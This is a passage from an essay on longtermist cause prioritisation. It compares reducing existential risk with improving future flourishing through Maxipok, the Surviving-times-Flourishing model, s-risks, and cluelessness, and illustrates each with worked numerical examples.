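The paper calls the first term existential impact and the second trajectory impact. Maxipok counts only existential impact. The world government that removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes the future 5% worse has an existential impact of +0.01 and a trajectory impact of -0.05. Action B has an existential impact of about +3.8 × 10¹⁰ and a trajectory impact of about -3.0 × 10¹⁰. Its trajectory impact is negative because it replaces dictatorships with common-sense utopias worth 8 trillion a year, while the average future without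 a catastrophe is worth 38 trillion.

Maxipok would still be a good guide if all OK futures were about equally valuable. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, likely futures fall into two clusters, one with value near zero and one very good, and nothing we do can produce a future outside them. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories".

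One argument for Dichotomy is that a good enough civilisation will keep improving until it is close to the best, as a planet's gravity captures any object that comes near enough. We have seen reasons to doubt that reflection would cause this improvement, or that wealth would make people generous enough. The paper adds that some selfish wants have no limit, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to be the richest person alive. Only one person can be the richest, so if many people want to be, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Others might spend their fortunes on mistaken moral aims, such as building endless temples to their god.

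A ceiling on value would also bring good futures closer together. If we use the earlier ceiling and count good and bad jointly, common-sense utopia scores 0.51 and the mixed civilisation 0.93. But very bad futures would not cluster unless badness has a limit too. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad, so making a hellish future smaller could be extremely valuable even if it prevented no catastrophe.

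The third argument is that the best use of resources might be over a thousand times as good as almost any other likely use. Futures devoted to it would then form one cluster, and all the rest would be worth almost nothing by comparison. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers a choice between ten years as good as the best experiences of your life and three days of the best experience possible, followed by almost ten years that are neither good nor bad. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so you should choose the three days if the best possible experience is more than about 1,200 times as good as the best you have had. The paper finds the ten years intuitively better, or at least the choice unclear. It leaves the general claim open, because evolution didn't design us for happiness and we may be unable to imagine what we are missing.

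Even if the claim is true, different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. If the group that would use resources best controls 10% of them, the future achieves about 10% of what it could. Raising that share to 11% makes the future a tenth better without preventing any catastrophe. This seems to be the best argument against Dichotomy, because it assumes only that no group gets everything. A donor who accepts this argument can still use Maxipok as a rough guide in cases like pandemics, where the main question is whether anyone survives.

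The paper proposes replacing Maxipok with a broader focus on "grand challenges", events around which our decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Extinction risks qualify easily. On the total view, a decision that shifts probability from dictatorship to utopia, as action B does, would qualify if it shifted about 0.4 percentage points.

### Surviving times Flourishing

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) sets out a simple way to compare preventing catastrophe with improving the futures in which we avoid it. William MacAskill and Philip Trammell approximate the expected value of the long-run future as

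S × F

S, for Surviving, is the probability of avoiding a near-zero-value future this century. F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we do avoid such a future, on a scale where the best feasible future is 1. The formula follows if we treat near-zero-value futures as worth nothing and assume that our actions don't change the chance of surviving later centuries. Under the second assumption, that chance doesn't affect the comparison.

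"Surviving" here means avoiding a near-zero future, which is one within a thousandth of zero on the scale. The permanent dictatorship scores 0.000025 on the total view, so people living under it have not "survived". Action B therefore counts as work on Surviving, even though it saves nobody from extinction, while action C counts as work on Flourishing.

Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%. Removing all risk of a near-zero future would raise the expected value by 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it by 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Even raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

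| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfecting Flourishing ÷ gain from perfecting Surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |

MacAskill and Trammell think the true ratio is around 100. This ratio is less impressive than it looks, because it compares closing the same fraction of two gaps of very different sizes. In the last row, closing 1% of the gap in Surviving raises S from 99% to 99.01%, while closing 1% of the gap in Flourishing raises F from 1% to 1.99%, which almost doubles the value of the future. The second change is worth much more, but we have no reason to expect it to take the same effort as the first.

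Trammell also points out that the worlds we save from catastrophe may be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. F then averages 10%. But if we learn that our efforts prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we are in the badly run world. The expected value of F falls to 1.9%, so preventing the catastrophe was worth only about a fifth of what we thought. In our example, action A still ranks above action C on the total view only if the futures it saves are worth more than 11 trillion a year on average.

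Forethought also considers a case in which rescued worlds are better than average. We don't know how much a given amount of computing power can do. If it can do a great deal, AI may become dangerous faster, but digital minds could also produce more value. Preventing an AI takeover would then be evidence that we live in a world with more to gain. MacAskill and Trammell find this less convincing because they are unsure how strong those connections are.

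How much good a donor can do also depends on how many people already work on a problem. Most people want to avoid dying, so governments may spend heavily on preventing extinction once they see the danger. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. By that standard, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of an event that would kill them all. Few people care as much about who should own distant galaxies. MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving.

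They also guess that it is 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on, which they consider the weakest part of their case. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but it can't set the rules for settling space, which would need international agreement. People who would lose from some reforms may resist them, as owners of AI systems might if those systems gained rights. Many of the questions won't arise until AI is far more advanced, so work on them today may prove irrelevant. If superintelligent AI is only a few years away, new fields of research may not develop in time.

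On the other side, MacAskill and Trammell recall that about a decade ago, research on preventing AI takeover seemed so hopeless that there was almost nowhere to work on it or donate. Dozens of organisations now work on it. Researchers made progress by studying small versions of the problem in the AI systems they had, and the same approach might work for other problems. Rules about mining asteroids could set a precedent for dividing up star systems, and decisions about which values to give today's AI could set one for more powerful systems. The progress on AI takeover is encouraging, but it is one success, and we hear less about fields where nobody found anything useful to do.

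If we multiply their three estimates, the greater neglect and greater difficulty of Flourishing roughly cancel out, and it is about 100 times as important as Surviving. Yet they conclude only that it is at least "in the same ballpark". This caution is sensible because each number is a guess, and an error in the estimate of difficulty could remove the whole advantage.

### Priority for s-risks

Maxipok ignores the difference between a mediocre future and a wonderful one, and between a bad future and a much worse one. People who focus on s-risks consider the second difference the most important. In the Surviving and Flourishing model, work on s-risks belongs to Flourishing, although it aims to make terrible futures less terrible.

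MacAskill suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than reducing s-risks, though he is far from certain. He expects people to create terrible things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. He also thinks s-risks are hard to reduce, and notes that many people who work on them have concluded that they are clueless about how to do it. He holds this view even though he gives suffering 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness.

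In our example, action C comes out best at weights in that range. At a weight of 4, it is worth 4.1 × 10¹⁰, against 2.2 × 10¹⁰ for action A and 0.8 × 10¹⁰ for action B. At a weight of 10, it is worth 10.1 × 10¹⁰, and action B comes second. So MacAskill's ranking must depend on his view that s-risks are rare and hard to reduce. Action C loses first place at a weight of 4 if it is twice as hard as action A, but at a weight of 10 it stays first until it is about 13 times as hard as action B.

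The choice is simpler for someone who accepts the asymmetry, because on that view action C is worth 1.0 × 10¹⁰, action B is worth nothing, and action A does harm. But people can support action C without accepting the asymmetry. It comes second on the total view, because raising a hundred billion beings from -100 to +10 is a huge gain even if suffering gets no extra weight. Preventing the mixed civilisation altogether would be much more controversial, since the total view ranks that civilisation above every other future in the example.

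### Whether effects wash out

Many people would reject actions B and C for a different reason. They think only extinction has predictable effects on the distant future, and that the effects of everything else will fade. In Tarsney's terms, they believe r is low for extinction and high for everything else.

Some evidence supports this. Tarsney cites research in which experts' political and economic forecasts were often little better than chance, and other studies in which forecasts got worse the further ahead people looked. Complex systems can magnify tiny differences, and hardly anyone in history seems to have correctly predicted the effects their actions would have centuries later.

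Tarsney thinks the main difficulty is knowing what to do, rather than having the power to do it. He imagines an ordinary person who knows the exact chances of every outcome of every possible action. This person could write a book of instructions for putting civilisation on a good path, and include enough new theorems and accurate predictions to persuade powerful people to follow it. If he is right, finding out which differences will last could be very valuable.

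In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill replies that things having always changed doesn't mean they always will. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it eventually settles in one slot. Besides technologies that could keep a regime in power, he describes one that could let people edit their own beliefs and desires. A religious zealot might choose to become permanently certain of their faith, and a party loyalist might choose never to stop supporting the party. Others could feel pressure to do the same to prove their commitment. If such people lived forever and held power, the views of one generation could last indefinitely.

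MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, and that most of the fall will come from things other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Variance measures how spread out the possible values are, as the average squared distance from their mean. If the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, the variance is 2,500. If events this century then make either value 79% likely, the variance falls to about 1,660, roughly a third less. A fall of this size would settle a great deal, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

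This is a personal judgement, and it depends on advanced AI arriving this century and on people using it to entrench their power or values. A fall in variance also doesn't measure how much we can influence the outcome, because events might settle a third of the uncertainty in ways that nobody could have predicted or changed.

*Beyond Existential Risk* points out that the view that only extinction has lasting effects also fails to support Maxipok, because it supports only the narrower aim of maximising the chance that a civilisation descended from ours survives. Anyone who also wants to prevent an AI takeover, which would probably replace one lasting civilisation with another, needs a different reason to dismiss action B.

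### Cluelessness

Even if some effects last, we may have no idea whether they are good or bad. Helping someone across the road is as likely to prevent a distant dictatorship as to cause one, so the possibilities cancel out. Hilary Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and contrasts it with a complex kind, in which we have reasons on both sides and can't weigh them against each other. For example, saving children from malaria may affect population growth, which may help or harm later generations in many ways. We have evidence about some of these effects, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

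One response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose we count suffering 20 times as heavily as happiness, keep the chance of dictatorship at 20%, and can say only that the chance of the mixed civilisation is between 1% and 30%, with common-sense utopia making up the rest. Survival is then worth anything from +5 trillion to -26 trillion a year. Action A is good under some of these probabilities and bad under others, so we can't say that it is better than doing nothing, worse, or equally good. Adding a small benefit, such as a cure for colds, wouldn't change this.

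Andreas Mogensen argues that this problem also affects ordinary charity. If we count all the distant effects, we may have no more reason to protect children from malaria than to give treats to seriously ill children. Tarsney's models don't resolve this problem because, as he acknowledges, they assume exact probabilities.

Unawareness is worse, because we can't assign even a range of probabilities to possibilities we have never thought of. Tarsney says that most of the existential risks that worry us now were unimaginable a hundred years ago. Someone drawing up a list of risks in the 1920s would have left out engineered viruses and superintelligent AI altogether, rather than giving them a low priority.

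Our own list of three futures surely leaves out a lot too. We could add a fourth called "something else", but we would have to guess its value. If it is 50% likely and could be worth anything from -800 to +800 trillion a year, that guess dominates the calculation for action A. This is less of a problem for actions B and C, because each compares two futures that we have described. Unforeseen side effects could still affect them.

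In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) develop two versions of the common-sense idea that we should set aside the consequences we are clueless about and act on the rest. In the bottom-up version, we set aside the beneficiaries we are clueless about and do what is best for the others. In the top-down version, we look for the largest groups of beneficiaries that, taken together, we are not clueless about, and do what is best for them.

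To see why these can conflict, suppose a project will affect Ann, Bob and Carol, and we have no idea how likely a certain coin is to land heads.

| | Ann | Bob | Carol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | +10 | -6 | -1 | +3 |
| Tails | -6 | +10 | -1 | +3 |

We are clueless about whether the project is good for Ann, and also about whether it is good for Bob. If we set both aside, only Carol's loss remains, so we should reject the project. Yet the total is +3 however the coin lands. Top-down bracketing gets this right because we are not clueless about the three people taken together. Kollin and colleagues accept that the bottom-up version can favour an option that is worse in every possible case, while the top-down version can't.

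Both versions can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, because which effects we set aside depends on which options we are comparing. Kollin and colleagues show that a natural way of extending their approach to a series of choices stops people from paying for a series of swaps that leads back to the option they started with. The answers may also depend on how we divide up the effects. Setting aside effects on one person at a time could lead to different decisions from setting aside effects on whole countries or centuries.

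They conclude that bracketing favours helping people in the near term over trying to shape the distant future. Whether it supports each of our three actions depends on who benefits and when. If the extinction that action A prevents would come soon, the action would save billions of people alive today, and we could support it for their sake even after setting aside everyone who might live later. We could support action B for the same reason if the dictatorship would take over within their lifetimes. Action C is harder to defend because nearly all the beings it would help are far in the future, unless people start creating digital minds within the next few decades and those minds can suffer.
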